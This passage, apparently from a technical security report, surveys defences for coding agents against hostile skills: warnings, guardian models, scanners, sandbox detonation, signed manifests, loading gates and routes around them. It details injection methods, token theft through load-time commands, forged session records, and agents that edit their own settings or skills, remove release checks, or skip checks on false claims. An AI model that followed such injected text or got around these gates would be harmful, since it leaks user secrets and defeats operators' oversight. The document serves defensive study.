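An operator can also add a warning to the system prompt. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 139 cases from Skill-Inject, using Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. Without a defence, 36.0% of the attacks succeeded. A general security policy of 48 rules reduced this to 26.6%. When the prompt instead named the exact attack in each case, which no real defender could do in advance, 23.0% still succeeded. The warning is in the same context as the hostile text, and it relies on the same model that the text is meant to influence. A warning can also make the agent less useful. In a smaller test by Jin and colleagues, trusted policy files reduced both the number of successful attacks on Codex and the number of tasks it completed.

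Fujinuma and colleagues got better results by placing a second model, called a guardian, between the agent and its skills. The attack success rate fell to 12.9% when the guardian filtered each file as the agent requested it, and to 7.2% when it rewrote all the skills before the session. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as both agent and guardian, the rate fell from 52.5% to 2.9% with filtering and 5.0% with rewriting. Part of the benefit probably comes from the software around the agent, which sends every file through the guardian, so hostile text can't make the agent skip that step.

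The guardian is still a model reading hostile text, and other phrasings of the same instructions got past it more often. On 43 cases selected because they were vulnerable to rephrasing, at least one phrasing worked in 81.4% with no guardian, 39.5% with rewriting and 18.6% with filtering. Rewriting also damaged some skills, removing about half of the presentation skill's documentation. The guardian reads each file without knowing the user's task, so it lacks the context that was the main reason for trusting a model with the check.

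Detectors that judge a skill before use have the same weakness. Schmotz and colleagues gave several models skills and asked whether they would recommend each one. The models recommended 88% to 99% of the clean skills. Among skills with an injection, Opus 4.5 still recommended 4.4% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini 35.3%. When the operator's policy authorised the injected action, the models should have recommended the skills, but Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 rejected every one. In *SkillScreen* (2026), a small model trained on labelled examples detected 95.6% of malicious skills, compared with 10.5% for a set of fixed rules, but its false alarms varied with the source of the skills.

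Even a good detector of this kind may pass the meeting-notes skill, because the detector hasn't seen what happened in the user's session, which determines whether the skill's statement is false.

### Whether newer models have solved the problem

Skill-Inject tested models from 2025, and the newest models in SkillSafetyBench are GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6. Defenders of the model-based check can fairly reply that later models are better at resisting these attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports figures from Anthropic's system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 5.5% of cases and against Opus 5 in 2.0%. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports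 results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes.

Other developers' models vary more. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the same card's finding that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 16.5% of cases against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI robustness scores of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. Recent models are not necessarily resistant, however. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* cites Gray Swan's public tracker, in which 15 attacks compromised Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*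 adds a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

These figures don't form a single ranking. VentureBeat points out that one developer may publish a robustness score against known attacks, while another may publish the success rate of an attacker who adapts to the model's responses. A 97% robustness score could be better or worse than a 2% success rate for an adaptive attacker.

It is also unclear whether any of these tests includes a hostile skill. The reports describe tests involving browsers, coding environments, computer use, and text returned by tools. Models could be much more vulnerable to hostile skills. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, according to VentureBeat, but fell for 15.5% of the attacks in SkillSafetyBench. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 4.7% success rate for a single strong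 attack on Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's benchmark, while the plainly harmful lines in Skill-Inject succeeded against the same model 15.9% of the time. The tests differ in too many ways to blame the gap on skills alone. The progress since then may well extend to skills, but a low score on a general injection test is weak evidence that it does.

### From one session to two hundred

Suppose further training brings a hostile skill's success rate down to 1% per session, and a team runs 200 sessions with the skill loaded. If the sessions are independent, the chance that no attack succeeds in any of them is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The chance of at least one successful attack is therefore about 87%.

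Sessions are independent if knowing the outcome of one does not help predict the outcome of another. This is doubtful for a single team, because its sessions share a model, a harness and the same hostile text, and an attack that has failed many times against that combination will probably fail again. If attempts were independent, the 4.7% attack success rate for one attempt against Opus 4.5 would rise to 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%.

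In the extreme case, the text always works on 1% of teams' setups and never on the rest. A given team's risk is then 1%, however many sessions it runs. But the author of a skill in a public registry doesn't need the attack to work on any particular team. If 200 unrelated teams install the skill, each with that 1% risk, the attack again has about an 87% chance of working on at least one of them.

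## What a loading gate checks before a skill is admitted

A gate that stops a hostile skill from loading protects a team even if the team's model would have followed the skill's instructions. Before admitting a skill, the gate can check its origin (who made it), integrity (whether anyone has changed it since), permissions (what it may do) and behaviour (what happens when an agent uses it).

The usual way to check origin and integrity is a digital signature. The author, or someone else who vouches for the skill, uses a secret key to compute a short code from the skill's files. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed those exact files. If even one character has changed, the check fails.

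A valid signature doesn't limit what a skill may do or show how it behaves. If the meeting-notes skill had its author's signature, that would confirm only that the false statement hadn't changed since the author signed it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) argues that trusting a skill for its signature is like assuming that a signed program contains no malware. A signer can also sign a list of the permissions a skill needs. The gate can then verify that the list is genuine, but the skill may still do something that isn't on it.

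### A manifest with five fields

Metere's paper, from May 2026, describes a gate that keeps these questions apart. It treats a skill as a manifest, its content, and a signature over both. The content is SKILL.md and the scripts it refers to. The manifest must have five fields:

- The label records how sensitive the skill is. It follows the model of military classification, with a rank, a set of compartments and limits on release.
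- The capabilities cover everything the skill's content intends to do, in a fixed vocabulary. The basic vocabulary has nine entries, including reading files under a given path, contacting a given host, starting a program and making a payment. It separates file changes that the harness can undo from those it can't.
- The signer field identifies a key in the trust root, the operator's list of keys whose signatures count.
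- The version is a whole number that only goes up. Once the harness has seen version 5, it refuses version 4, so an attacker can't bring back an old release with a known flaw.
- The verification level records how far anyone has examined the skill's behaviour.

A skill has one of four verification levels. The default is *unverified*, meaning nobody has made any claim about the skill's behaviour. It becomes *declared* when a trusted signer has examined the content and vouches that its effects stay within the listed capabilities. To reach *tested*, it must also pass a trial among agents prompted to be destructive, in which the log of approved actions must match the changes to a set of sample files. The *formal* level requires a machine-checkable proof that the skill stays within its capabilities. At higher levels, the harness asks a person to approve fewer of the skill's actions.

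These labels give less assurance than their names suggest. The Declared label depends on how carefully one person read the skill, and Metere says the signer's professional reputation backs it. The Tested label depends on whether the log matches the files. A skill that deletes a file can pass if the harness approved and logged the deletion, so the label is better evidence that the log is accurate than that the skill is harmless.

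Metere prefers fixed trust levels to a continuous score because an agent might argue for one small increase after another until its score is high. An auditor can also check a fixed level, and an operator can revoke it all at once.

### The seven loading steps for the charts skill

Suppose a colleague of the user copies the charts skill from the public registry and writes a manifest for it. The manifest lets the skill read the team's data folder and make undoable changes in a charts folder. The colleague marks the skill as tested and signs it. The team, however, has authorised this colleague to vouch for skills only up to the declared level. The harness goes through Metere's steps in order and stops at the first failure:

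1. The harness reads the manifest and rejects it if a mandatory field is missing or an unknown one is present. The charts manifest has the right fields. The copy on the registry, which came without a manifest, would have failed here.
2. It looks up the signer in the trust root and finds the colleague's key.
3. It checks the signature against the manifest and the content. Nobody has changed either since the colleague signed, so the signature is valid.
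4. It compares the skill's label with the highest classification this signer may sign. The label says ordinary internal data, which the colleague may sign.
5. It compares the label with the clearance of the person running the agent, and the user's clearance is high enough.
6. It compares the verification level with the highest level the signer may attest. The manifest claims tested and the colleague may attest only declared, so the harness rejects the skill.
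7. It would now register the skill's capabilities and level with the action gate, but charts doesn't get this far.

The harness logs the reason and aborts the load. The skill passes if the colleague lowers the level to "declared" and signs again, which is necessary because the signature also covers the manifest.

The manifest and the meeting-notes skill both contain a claim that somebody has already done the checking. The manifest's claim is in a field that the harness compares with a list of who may make it. The claim in the meeting-notes skill is part of its ordinary content, so no step examines it.

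Even an unverified skill needs a signature from a key in the trust root. A team that wants to try a stranger's skill therefore has to find someone trusted to sign it. The signature identifies the signer rather than the author, so the origin check in this design mostly establishes who vouches for a skill.

The schema also leaves some details for the builder to settle. An entry in the trust root holds a key and a maximum classification, but not the maximum verification level that the sixth step needs. None of the seven steps compares version numbers. The verification level is a mandatory field, yet the sixth step has a default for when it is absent.

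### Deciding early and freezing the result

Metere requires the operator, or an automated pipeline acting for the operator, to set verification levels before the harness reads any outside input. If a level could rise during a session, something in the session would have to justify the increase, and by then the session may contain hostile text that could influence the decision. The seven loading steps run at startup for the same reason.

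The other rule is that nobody can alter a loaded skill during the session without leaving a trace. If the agent tries to edit a skill or its manifest, the harness must ask for approval and log the attempt, even if approval is denied. The log must include hashes of the text before and after, which are short fingerprints that change whenever the text does. An approved edit produces a new skill, which someone has to verify before the next session. Without this rule, an agent could rewrite a verified skill, and the skill would keep the level given to its old text. For the deploy skill, the rule would stop the model from quietly deleting the release check, but the model could still ignore the check.

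The set of loaded skills is also frozen. Metere counts a skill as loaded if the model can reach its content, so a harness could presumably still activate admitted skills only when a task needs them. But if the user later asked for charts and that required a new skill, the harness would have to restart and repeat its loading steps.

Current products are more flexible than Metere's rule. Claude Code usually picks up a skill that someone adds during a session, and OpenAI says Codex detects newly installed skills automatically. A builder who adopted the rule would have to explain the restart to users who are used to fetching a skill in the middle of a task.

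Metere works for Enclawed, the company behind the reference implementation, and derived the schema from that product. The paper's experiments test its audit criterion and the control of individual actions, but none measures how many malicious skills the seven steps would keep out.

### Scanners and what their alarms are worth

The seven steps establish who may vouch for a skill's behaviour, but someone still has to find out what that behaviour is. Most registries and companies that check skills use scanners, because there are thousands to assess. A scanner searches a skill's files for suspicious patterns or asks a language model to judge them. It doesn't run the files, so a gate that relies on its verdict is relying on an estimate of the skill's behaviour.

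Guo and colleagues ran several scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills:

| Scanner | Malicious skills detected | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) |

The cautious scanners respond only to explicit signs of an attack. The harmful step in a malicious skill often shows none, because it looks like a believable prerequisite or an ordinary instruction.

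Half the skills in this test were malicious, a far larger share than on a registry. Suppose a registry holds 100,000 skills and 160 are malicious, about the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed. At the rates in the table, Sentry's scanner would detect 157 of the 160 but also flag about 23,400 harmless skills, so only one flagged skill in 150 would be malicious. VirusTotal would flag about 100 harmless skills and miss 125 of the malicious ones. These figures are rough because the benign skills in the benchmark may not resemble those on a real registry. Even so, a registry that blocked everything the most sensitive scanners flagged would clearly lose a large part of its catalogue.

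A registry can instead use the scanner to decide which skills a person should read. *SkillScreen* sends skills with high scores to human review. It scores only the Markdown text, so detecting hostile behaviour that exists only in a bundled script requires another tool.

All of these rates also apply only to attackers who haven't prepared for the scanner. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight scanners on disguised versions of known malicious skills, and the scanners missed most of them.

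### Running the skill in a sandbox

Ji and colleagues conclude that a gate should judge a skill by what it does when it runs. Their tool, SkillDetonate, has an agent use the skill inside a sandbox and records the resulting requests to the operating system. When the agent or a script opens a sensitive file, such as one that normally holds keys, SkillDetonate returns a unique marker instead of the contents, then tracks that marker through files, programs and the model's output.

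The tool reports a skill that sends marked data to an outside address not on an approved list. It also reports breaches of integrity, where a skill writes outside approved folders or installs or runs a program from an untrusted source. Tracking marked data mainly helps avoid false alarms. When Ji and colleagues removed this tracking, detection fell only from 96.7% to 95.8%, but false alarms rose from 2% to 16%. Many harmless skills open a sensitive file or use the network, and without the markers the tool couldn't distinguish them from skills that steal data.

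SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of synthetic attacks, including disguised versions, and falsely flagged 2% of benign skills. It detected 87.3% of real malicious skills from the collection by Guo and colleagues.

The 2% false-alarm rate comes from three false alarms in 150 tests on benign skills from the synthetic set, so the rate on a real registry could be quite different. Even at 2%, a registry with 160 malicious skills in 100,000 would get about 2,000 false alarms and 140 detections. For the real attacks, Ji and colleagues tested 622 of the 703 skills, leaving out those whose harmful effect they couldn't reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate would have missed all the others, its detection rate on the full collection would be about 77%.

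Checking each skill takes about 153 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for Cisco's scanner. Ji and colleagues consider this acceptable for a check that runs once per skill, and it probably is, since an operator can test many skills in parallel.

SkillDetonate missed hostile instructions in real skills mainly because the agent in the sandbox read them but didn't carry them out. With no harmful effect to observe, SkillDetonate passes the skill. A more cautious test agent therefore makes a worse detector, because a skill it declines to follow can still reach users whose model does follow it. Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent to follow every instruction in the sandbox. They also warn that a skill might behave differently during testing, a problem that malware analysts have long faced and only partly solved.

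### What a proof of containment covers

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, tries to prove what a skill can do in any run, as the formal level requires, whereas a sandbox shows only what the skill did in particular runs. The property to be proved is "capability containment", which means that every capability that appears in a session is declared in the manifest.

Metere handles a skill's scripts and the model separately because scripts are fixed programs and the model's output is unpredictable. An analyser works out every effect the scripts could have, without running them. Where the effects are unclear, it overestimates them, so code that builds and runs other code counts as capable of anything. Metere does not analyse the model and assumes that it may request any action. The harness passes requests to the outside world through a single function, which accepts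 only capabilities in the manifest. A further search looks for a sequence of tool calls, typically up to about 100 calls long, that changes something without a matching approved entry in the log. A check during the session covers longer sequences.

The paper's worked example is a skill that fetches and summarises web pages. Its manifest declared that it fetched pages and read files in a cache folder, but the analysis found that the script also wrote to that folder. The undeclared write was harmless, but a signature can't reveal this kind of mismatch between a skill's manifest and its behaviour. The operator then either extends the manifest or changes the script.

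The argument assumes that the harness is correct and that the analyser never misses an effect. The code released with the paper doesn't fully meet the second assumption, because it finds effects by matching text patterns, and a pattern list can omit a function that sends data or deletes files. The code also searches by trying every sequence of calls. With the example's three capabilities and 100 calls, there are 4^100 sequences, or about 10^60, too many for any computer to try. Metere estimates that this method is practical for up to ten capabilities and eight calls. Stronger analysers and solvers can replace both parts, but an operator has to add them.

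The proof also establishes less than the definition requires. Under the definition, a session breaks containment as soon as the model requests an undeclared capability, even if the harness refuses. The proof shows only that such a request can't reach the outside world. That weaker result is still the useful one, because a refused request does no harm.

Metere lists three things the guarantee does not cover. The model can reveal sensitive information in an ordinary message to the user, which needs no capability. The outside world can change between the approval of an action and its execution. And a person can approve something under pressure or deception.

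For attacks on the agent's checks, the larger gap is that these methods examine a skill's effects, and skipping a check isn't an action. Suppose the meeting-notes skill declares one capability, writing to the notes folder. It could stay within that capability in every session, and so earn the formal level, while its text still states that all checks have been done. SkillDetonate would pass it too, because no secret leaves the machine and no file changes outside the approved folder. The harm comes later, when the agent skips a check while working on another task.

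### The time between review and use

Any review applies to the skill as it was at the time, but the agent may use it months later. The simplest problem is that the files may have changed by then. Pinning prevents this by fixing the exact version that was reviewed, usually by its hash. Ji and colleagues suggest recording a hash when a scanner examines the skill and comparing it before every run. This would break skills that update themselves, although an operator who cares about review may see that as an advantage. A skill may also install other software, and if it asks for any recent version of a library, the library can still change even when the skill is pinned.

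Pinning covers only the files in the package. When Air Security changed the page behind its test skill in June 2026, the skill's files stayed the same, so a signature or hash would have remained valid. A manifest that limited the skill to that web address wouldn't have helped either, because the address didn't change. A gate could refuse skills that take instructions from outside pages, but it would also reject many legitimate skills that refer to current documentation.

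The company's claim to have reached about 26,000 agents deserves some doubt, because nobody has confirmed it independently and the company was launching its own skill marketplace at the time (The Hacker News, 2026). The demonstration script only sent back the user's email address. The weakness itself is not in dispute, and Anthropic's documentation warns that content a skill fetches can change after someone has vetted the skill.

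A skill's behaviour can also change even if every file and page stays the same. Reviewing it with one model shows little about how another will respond to the same text, and a statement that was true during review may be false by the time the agent reads it.

### OWASP's list and current products

OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its rankings of web security risks, has drawn up a similar list for skills. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) is still at version 0.5 and gives the main countermeasures for each risk:

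| Risk | Severity | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | Critical | Signing, registry scanning |
| Supply chain compromise | Critical | Provenance, transparency logs |
| Over-privileged skills | High | Least-privilege manifests |
| Insecure metadata | High | Static analysis, manifest checks |
| Unsafe deserialization | High | Safe parsers, sandboxed loading |
| Weak isolation | High | Containers, sandboxing |
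| Update drift | Medium | Pinning, hash verification |
| Poor scanning | Medium | Behavioural and semantic scanning |
| No governance | Medium | Inventory, audit, identity controls |
| Cross-platform reuse | Medium | Universal format, renewed validation |

Provenance here means a record of where a skill came from, and a transparency log is a public record of every release. Deserialization turns a stored file, such as a skill's header, back into data that software can use. An unsafe parser may run code hidden in the file during this step.

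The countermeasures cover origin, integrity, permissions and behaviour, and OWASP says no single one is sufficient. Signing is an odd first choice against malicious skills, since an attacker can sign too. It helps mainly when a registry also verifies its publishers' identities, as OWASP recommends. The entry on malicious skills covers text that a skill writes into an agent's memory file to influence future sessions, but none of the ten headings is about text that makes an agent skip its checks.

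The controls in today's products mostly concern where a skill comes from. Many apply to plugins, which are packages that can contain skills and other components. Anthropic lets an organisation that manages Claude Code centrally use the setting strictKnownMarketplaces to restrict which plugin marketplaces its users can add. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of a setting with the same name for Copilot's command-line tool and the editor VS Code. It lets users install plugins only from marketplaces on their company's list.

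According to *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a guide by the security vendor PromptArmor, Claude Code doesn't restrict marketplaces until an administrator sets a list of allowed ones, and an empty list blocks them all. Claude Code also enforces the list when it updates a plugin, so an unlisted marketplace that a user added before the policy existed can't keep supplying new versions.

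OpenAI's workspace controls work by role. According to OpenAI, an administrator can make a plugin available for members to install, have it installed for them by default, or disable some plugins entirely. An individual Codex user can disable a skill in a configuration file without deleting it. Anthropic lets the owners of an organisation's account turn skills off, which also removes skills already synced to Claude Code. The quality of these decisions about which skills people should have depends on the review behind them.

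A Claude Code marketplace is a file that lists plugins and the source of each one. Anthropic supports pinning a source to a "ref" or a "sha", but pinning is optional. A ref is a name, such as a branch, that its owner can later move to different content. A sha identifies one exact state of the files, so it is the stronger choice for a skill that someone has reviewed. The source can also be a command that creates the plugin's folder on the user's machine, so a reviewer of the marketplace file may have no finished package to inspect.

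Signatures are much less common. The skill format requires a name and a description but no signature, and OWASP says skill registries largely lack the provenance controls of older software registries. ClawHub, where the ClawHavoc campaign took place, required no code signing. A company can get part of this protection by combining a marketplace list with exact pins, since the list limits where a skill comes from and the pin shows that nobody has changed it. Unlike Metere's verification level, neither records who examined the skill or what they found.

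Approving a marketplace means trusting every skill its maintainers accept. Air Security wanted credibility for its test skill, so it submitted the skill to a well-known marketplace repository with 156 skills, and the maintainers accepted it within a few days. A company that had approved that repository would have approved the test skill too.

Administrators can control permission rules more firmly than the choice of skills. Anthropic describes a file that makes Claude Code ignore permission rules in user and project settings, and can also turn off the mode that skips permission prompts. If a skill's text leads the model to add a rule there that allows the release command, the rule has no effect, even if nobody has recognised the skill as hostile.

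The marketplace settings wouldn't necessarily block the charts skill. They apply to plugins from a marketplace, but Claude Code and Codex also find skills in the user's current project folder. If the user copies the charts folder there, or downloads a project that already contains it, the marketplace list won't block it.

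## Whether loaded text can get around the loading gate

The marketplace list can omit the charts skill even without an attack. The meeting-notes text is a separate danger, because the model may still rely on that text's claim about completed checks when the user asks for charts. A properly built gate should block the charts skill whether or not the model relies on that claim.

### The argument for the gate

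The case for such a gate has four premises:

1. The harness runs the gate.
2. Every route by which skill text reaches the context passes through the gate.
3. The agent cannot write to the gate's rules, its keys or the stored skills.
4. The gate's decision does not depend on anything the model says.

If all four hold, text already in the context cannot get an unverified skill admitted.

Text in the context can only change what the model requests. The gate's decision is a function, admit(*s*, *r*, *k*), of the skill's files *s*, the rules *r* and the keys *k*. The meeting-notes text could change that decision only by keeping the function from running, altering one of its inputs, or becoming one. The harness runs the function on every route, so the model can't skip it. The agent can't write to *s*, *r* or *k*, and the function takes no input from the model. The decision for charts is therefore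 the same whether or not the meeting-notes text is in the context.

"Unverified" here means only that the skill would fail the gate's test in a session with an empty context. If a trusted colleague signs a hostile skill by mistake, the gate will admit it, and the argument does not rule this out. The model also still chooses which skills to request, but the gate will refuse the charts skill however many times the model requests it.

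These requirements are more than fifty years old. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access a program makes to data or devices. Anderson required that programs can't bypass it, that they can't tamper with it, and that it is small enough to analyse and test completely. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called the first requirement complete mediation, meaning that the system checks every access to every object, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. They were also suspicious of systems that remember the result of an old check. Both points matter for agents, which resume old sessions and keep skills from one session to the next.

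None of the four premises includes Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small and testable, so a gate that meets all four could still let charts in through a programming error. Anderson did not need to add that the monitor must ignore a program's claims about itself, because the monitor he described decides by comparing requests with stored permissions. A gate for skills can be influenced by such claims once a language model takes part in the decision.

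### A gate that is only a sentence

Suppose the team's only gate is a sentence in the system prompt that tells the model to load only signed skills. The harness checks nothing, and the model reads the sentence in the same context as the meeting-notes text. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-0 by Default* that such a rule fails all of Anderson's requirements. The model might not follow it, injected text can override it, and nobody can verify its effect, because the effect depends on a neural network. The fix is to move the rule into the harness, for example as a deny rule.

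Real products mix the two. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes a header field that stops the model from activating a skill on its own, and recommends it for skills like deploy. If the model tries anyway, Claude Code blocks the call and tells the model not to carry out the deploy steps another way. The block works regardless of what is in the context. But the steps may be ordinary commands that the model can run without the skill, and only the instruction guards against that.

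A user can lift the restriction by typing the skill's name with a slash in the middle of a message. The name counts as permission for that message, and the model judges from the wording whether the user actually asked to run the skill. Skill text can't add the name to the user's message, but it can influence how the model interprets the message.

### Routes that miss the gate

Coverage is probably the hardest premise to meet. A dedicated loading tool gives the gate a place to act, but even a harness that has one usually leaves the model its ordinary file-reading tool. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code lets reads run without asking even in Manual mode. If a rule blocks the charts skill, the model may still be able to read its instructions as a file. The harness would presumably ignore any tool approvals in the header, since it treats the file as plain text, but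 the model could still follow the instructions.

A rule that covers only the file-reading tool still lets the agent read files through the shell, so it is safer to keep unverified skills where the agent's process can't read them. Claude Code has a setting that makes it ask, in every mode, before file-reading commands reach outside the working folders, but the setting covers only commands that Claude Code recognises as reading files. A sandbox enforced by the operating system doesn't depend on recognising the command.

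Builders who write their own gate can leave a similar gap. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, lets the builder's code approve or refuse tool calls in a function called canUseTool. Anthropic warns that this function never receives calls the harness has already approved through an allow rule or a permissive mode. A loading gate in canUseTool would miss any loads approved this way, without raising an error.

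Claude Code has several other routes, most of them useful features:

| Route | What brings the text into the context |
|---|---|
| Description of an installed skill | The harness lists it at the start of the session |
| Skill in a subfolder of the project | The model reads or edits a file in that subfolder |
| Skill in a folder outside the project | The user adds the folder to the session |
| Skill from the user's claude.ai account | The harness checks for changes about every ten minutes during work |
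| Skill preloaded into a subagent | The harness inserts the full text when the subagent starts |
| Skill text in a saved conversation | The user resumes the session |

Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious Coding Agent Skills and the Risk of Dynamic Context* (2026) points out that a package in a subfolder of a large repository can include its own skills, even if the top-level folder looks clean. These skills become available when the model works on a nearby file, so the set of available skills can grow during a task. A gate that runs only at startup would not check them unless it searched every subfolder.

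An organisation can close several of these routes at once. Anthropic documents a centrally managed setting, strictPluginOnlyCustomization, that can lock skills to plugin sources. Sessions under that lock don't download skills from the user's account. Together with a list of approved marketplaces, this should keep a copy of charts in the project folder from loading as a skill, but it wouldn't stop the model from reading the file.

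### Descriptions and resumed sessions

A gate that acts only at activation can't block a skill's description, which is already in the context by then. In Claude Code, the description and an optional field on when to use the skill can together take up to 1,536 characters in the list. If the author leaves out the description, Claude Code uses the first non-empty line of the body, so a line that a reviewer might expect to load later loads at the start. The header field that stops the model from activating a skill also keeps its description out of the context. But the skill's author writes the header, so a team can't rely on a stranger to include that field. Users can restrict activation in their own settings instead.

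For skills from a claude.ai account, Claude Code also removes control characters from this text and escapes angle brackets, so that a description can't imitate the harness's own formatting. This leaves false statements in plain words unchanged. The more complete fix is to run the gate before the harness builds the list, as Metere's loading steps do at startup.

flyingpenguin's *AI Loading Unsigned Markdown Is a Context-Trust Defect*, a blog post, claims that loading a skill is not a tool call and so never reaches a permission prompt. That is right for the description. It is too broad for the body, because Claude Code does block some of the model's attempts to activate a skill.

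Resuming a session is the kind of recovery step Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind. Li, Huang and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI by adding a harmless forged record to a saved conversation. All three loaded it as a message from the user in each of their eight runs. They ignored records in the wrong format, but none checked where a correctly formatted record came from. An attacker needs write access to the user's files to do this, so it isn't easy to do from outside. But the agent itself may have that access. Both Claude Code and Codex could rewrite their own conversation files in the mode that skips permission prompts.

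Skill text could return by the same route without any forgery. If the saved conversation includes the meeting-notes text, deleting the skill from disk leaves that copy in place. Li, Huang and colleagues want harnesses to verify what they load when resuming a conversation, which would mean applying the gate again to any skill text in it.

### Commands that run while a skill loads

Datadog tested whether a model's own judgement can stop the commands that Claude Code runs before the model reads a skill. It used Clawsights, a skill that offered users a ranking of their Claude Code activity and sent their GitHub access token to its website along with a usage report. Datadog changed the destination to a server it controlled and ran the skill with Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. The model recognised the theft and refused.

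Datadog then moved the theft into commands that run during loading. The commands had already run when the model announced that it would not execute the skill. In later tests without this change, Opus 4.7 repeatedly ran the skill and didn't identify the theft. Datadog doesn't give the number of runs and sells protection against such attacks, but Anthropic's documentation confirms the order of events.

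The model therefore inspects the text too late to stop these commands. A gate run by the harness can stop them only if it decides before the harness starts preparing the text. Even then, a signature on SKILL.md covers the command but not its output, which may differ on each run. Nobody has reviewed that output, but it enters the context as part of a reviewed skill.

Organisations can set disableSkillShellExecution to turn the feature off for user, project, plugin and added-folder skills. According to flyingpenguin, this setting isn't on by default. When Claude Code runs on the user's own machine, it doesn't execute loading commands in skills from a claude.ai account.

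Tool approvals in a skill's header have a related weakness. According to earlier documentation, a project skill's approvals took effect only after the user accepted the trust dialog. In the version of 24 November 2026, Anthropic says they take effect without this step, even in an unattended run in a folder the user has never trusted. An organisation can block these approvals by allowing only centrally managed permission rules.

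### Skills that change between sessions

Suppose the meeting-notes text leads the agent to remove the release check from the deploy skill. The check will still be missing when the user starts a new session without meeting-notes. If the gate checks only that the team approved a skill called deploy, it will admit the edited file. In Claude Code, the edit can take effect within the same session.

It is not entirely clear whether Claude Code asks before such an edit. It has a list of protected paths and never automatically approves writes to them, except in the mode that skips prompts and in some planning sessions. brewpirate's *Permission modes*, a set of unofficial notes, says that in the mode that skips prompts, Claude Code doesn't ask before writing to the skills folder, because Claude routinely modifies skills. At least one user reports the opposite. flyingpenguin notes that Claude Code's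 sandbox blocks commands from rewriting settings files but not skill files, even though a skill can also grant permissions.

Claude Code sometimes writes skills by design. Its bundled verify skill builds and runs the user's application to confirm that a change works. If Claude Code has to work out how to do this, it saves the steps as a new project skill, which then replaces the bundled one. Recent versions also require the model to run a project skill named verify before each commit, except for changes to documentation or tests, and this requirement is itself an instruction to the model. One session can therefore write the check that later sessions rely on. Nobody seems to have reported an attack through this file, but hostile text in the context while the model writes it could affect every later check.

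A skill's name is also a weak basis for trust because another skill with the same name can override it. Claude Code prefers a personal skill to a project skill of the same name, and an organisation-wide skill to both. A new personal skill called deploy would therefore replace the team's version without anyone editing the team's file. The team can avoid this by having an administrator install deploy in the organisation-wide folder, where an agent running with an ordinary user's rights normally can't write.

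A hash or signature solves most of the problem if the gate checks it on every load. The agent can still edit a skill file, but the edited skill then fails the check and the gate refuses to load it. The premise about write access can therefore be weaker for skill files. It must stay strict for the rules and the list of trusted keys, because an agent that could add its own key could sign its own edits.

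Current agents don't always protect those files. Li, Huang and colleagues found that, with permission prompts off, all three agents could write to their own settings files, and Gemini CLI could also do so in the mode that accepts edits automatically. The experiment didn't show that the agents would obey the changes. Claude Code ignores some such changes. For example, a project's settings file can't start a terminal session in the mode that skips prompts, though the user's personal settings file can. For an organisation, centrally managed settings are the better place for the gate's rules, as long as the agent can't write to them.

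Skill synchronisation is a partial remedy. If the agent edits the local copy of a skill from a claude.ai account, the edit never reaches the account, and a later download can overwrite it. Datadog recommends requiring code review for changes to a repository's Claude folder, so that someone at least reads an edited project skill before it reaches colleagues.

### A model as the gatekeeper

A harness can run the gate and still leave the decision to a model. Suppose it sends the charts skill's files to a second model, asks whether they are safe, and admits the skill if the answer is yes. If the second model sees only those files, the already loaded meeting-notes text can't influence its answer. But the text in the charts files can, so this gate may still admit a hostile skill.

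The result is worse if the second model also reads the conversation or the agent's reasons for wanting the skill. The conversation can contain the meeting-notes text, and the agent may repeat that text's false claim in its own words when it gives its reasons.

Codex and Claude Code's auto mode, now the default on several plans, already use models in this way to review actions, though not to admit skills. Li, Huang and colleagues examined both reviewers and found that, in all ten combinations tested, the products blocked the action when the reviewing model failed to give a usable reply. When the reviewer worked, Codex approved all 30 harmless actions and Claude Code approved 14 of 15.

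Both reviewers read the text of the proposed action, which the agent wrote. Codex's reviewer also reads tool output and the agent's justification, and Codex stores the reviewer's verdict in a file the agent can write to. The experiment shows that hostile text can reach both reviewers, but it doesn't measure how easily such text could persuade them, because Li, Huang and colleagues didn't try to get a harmful action approved.

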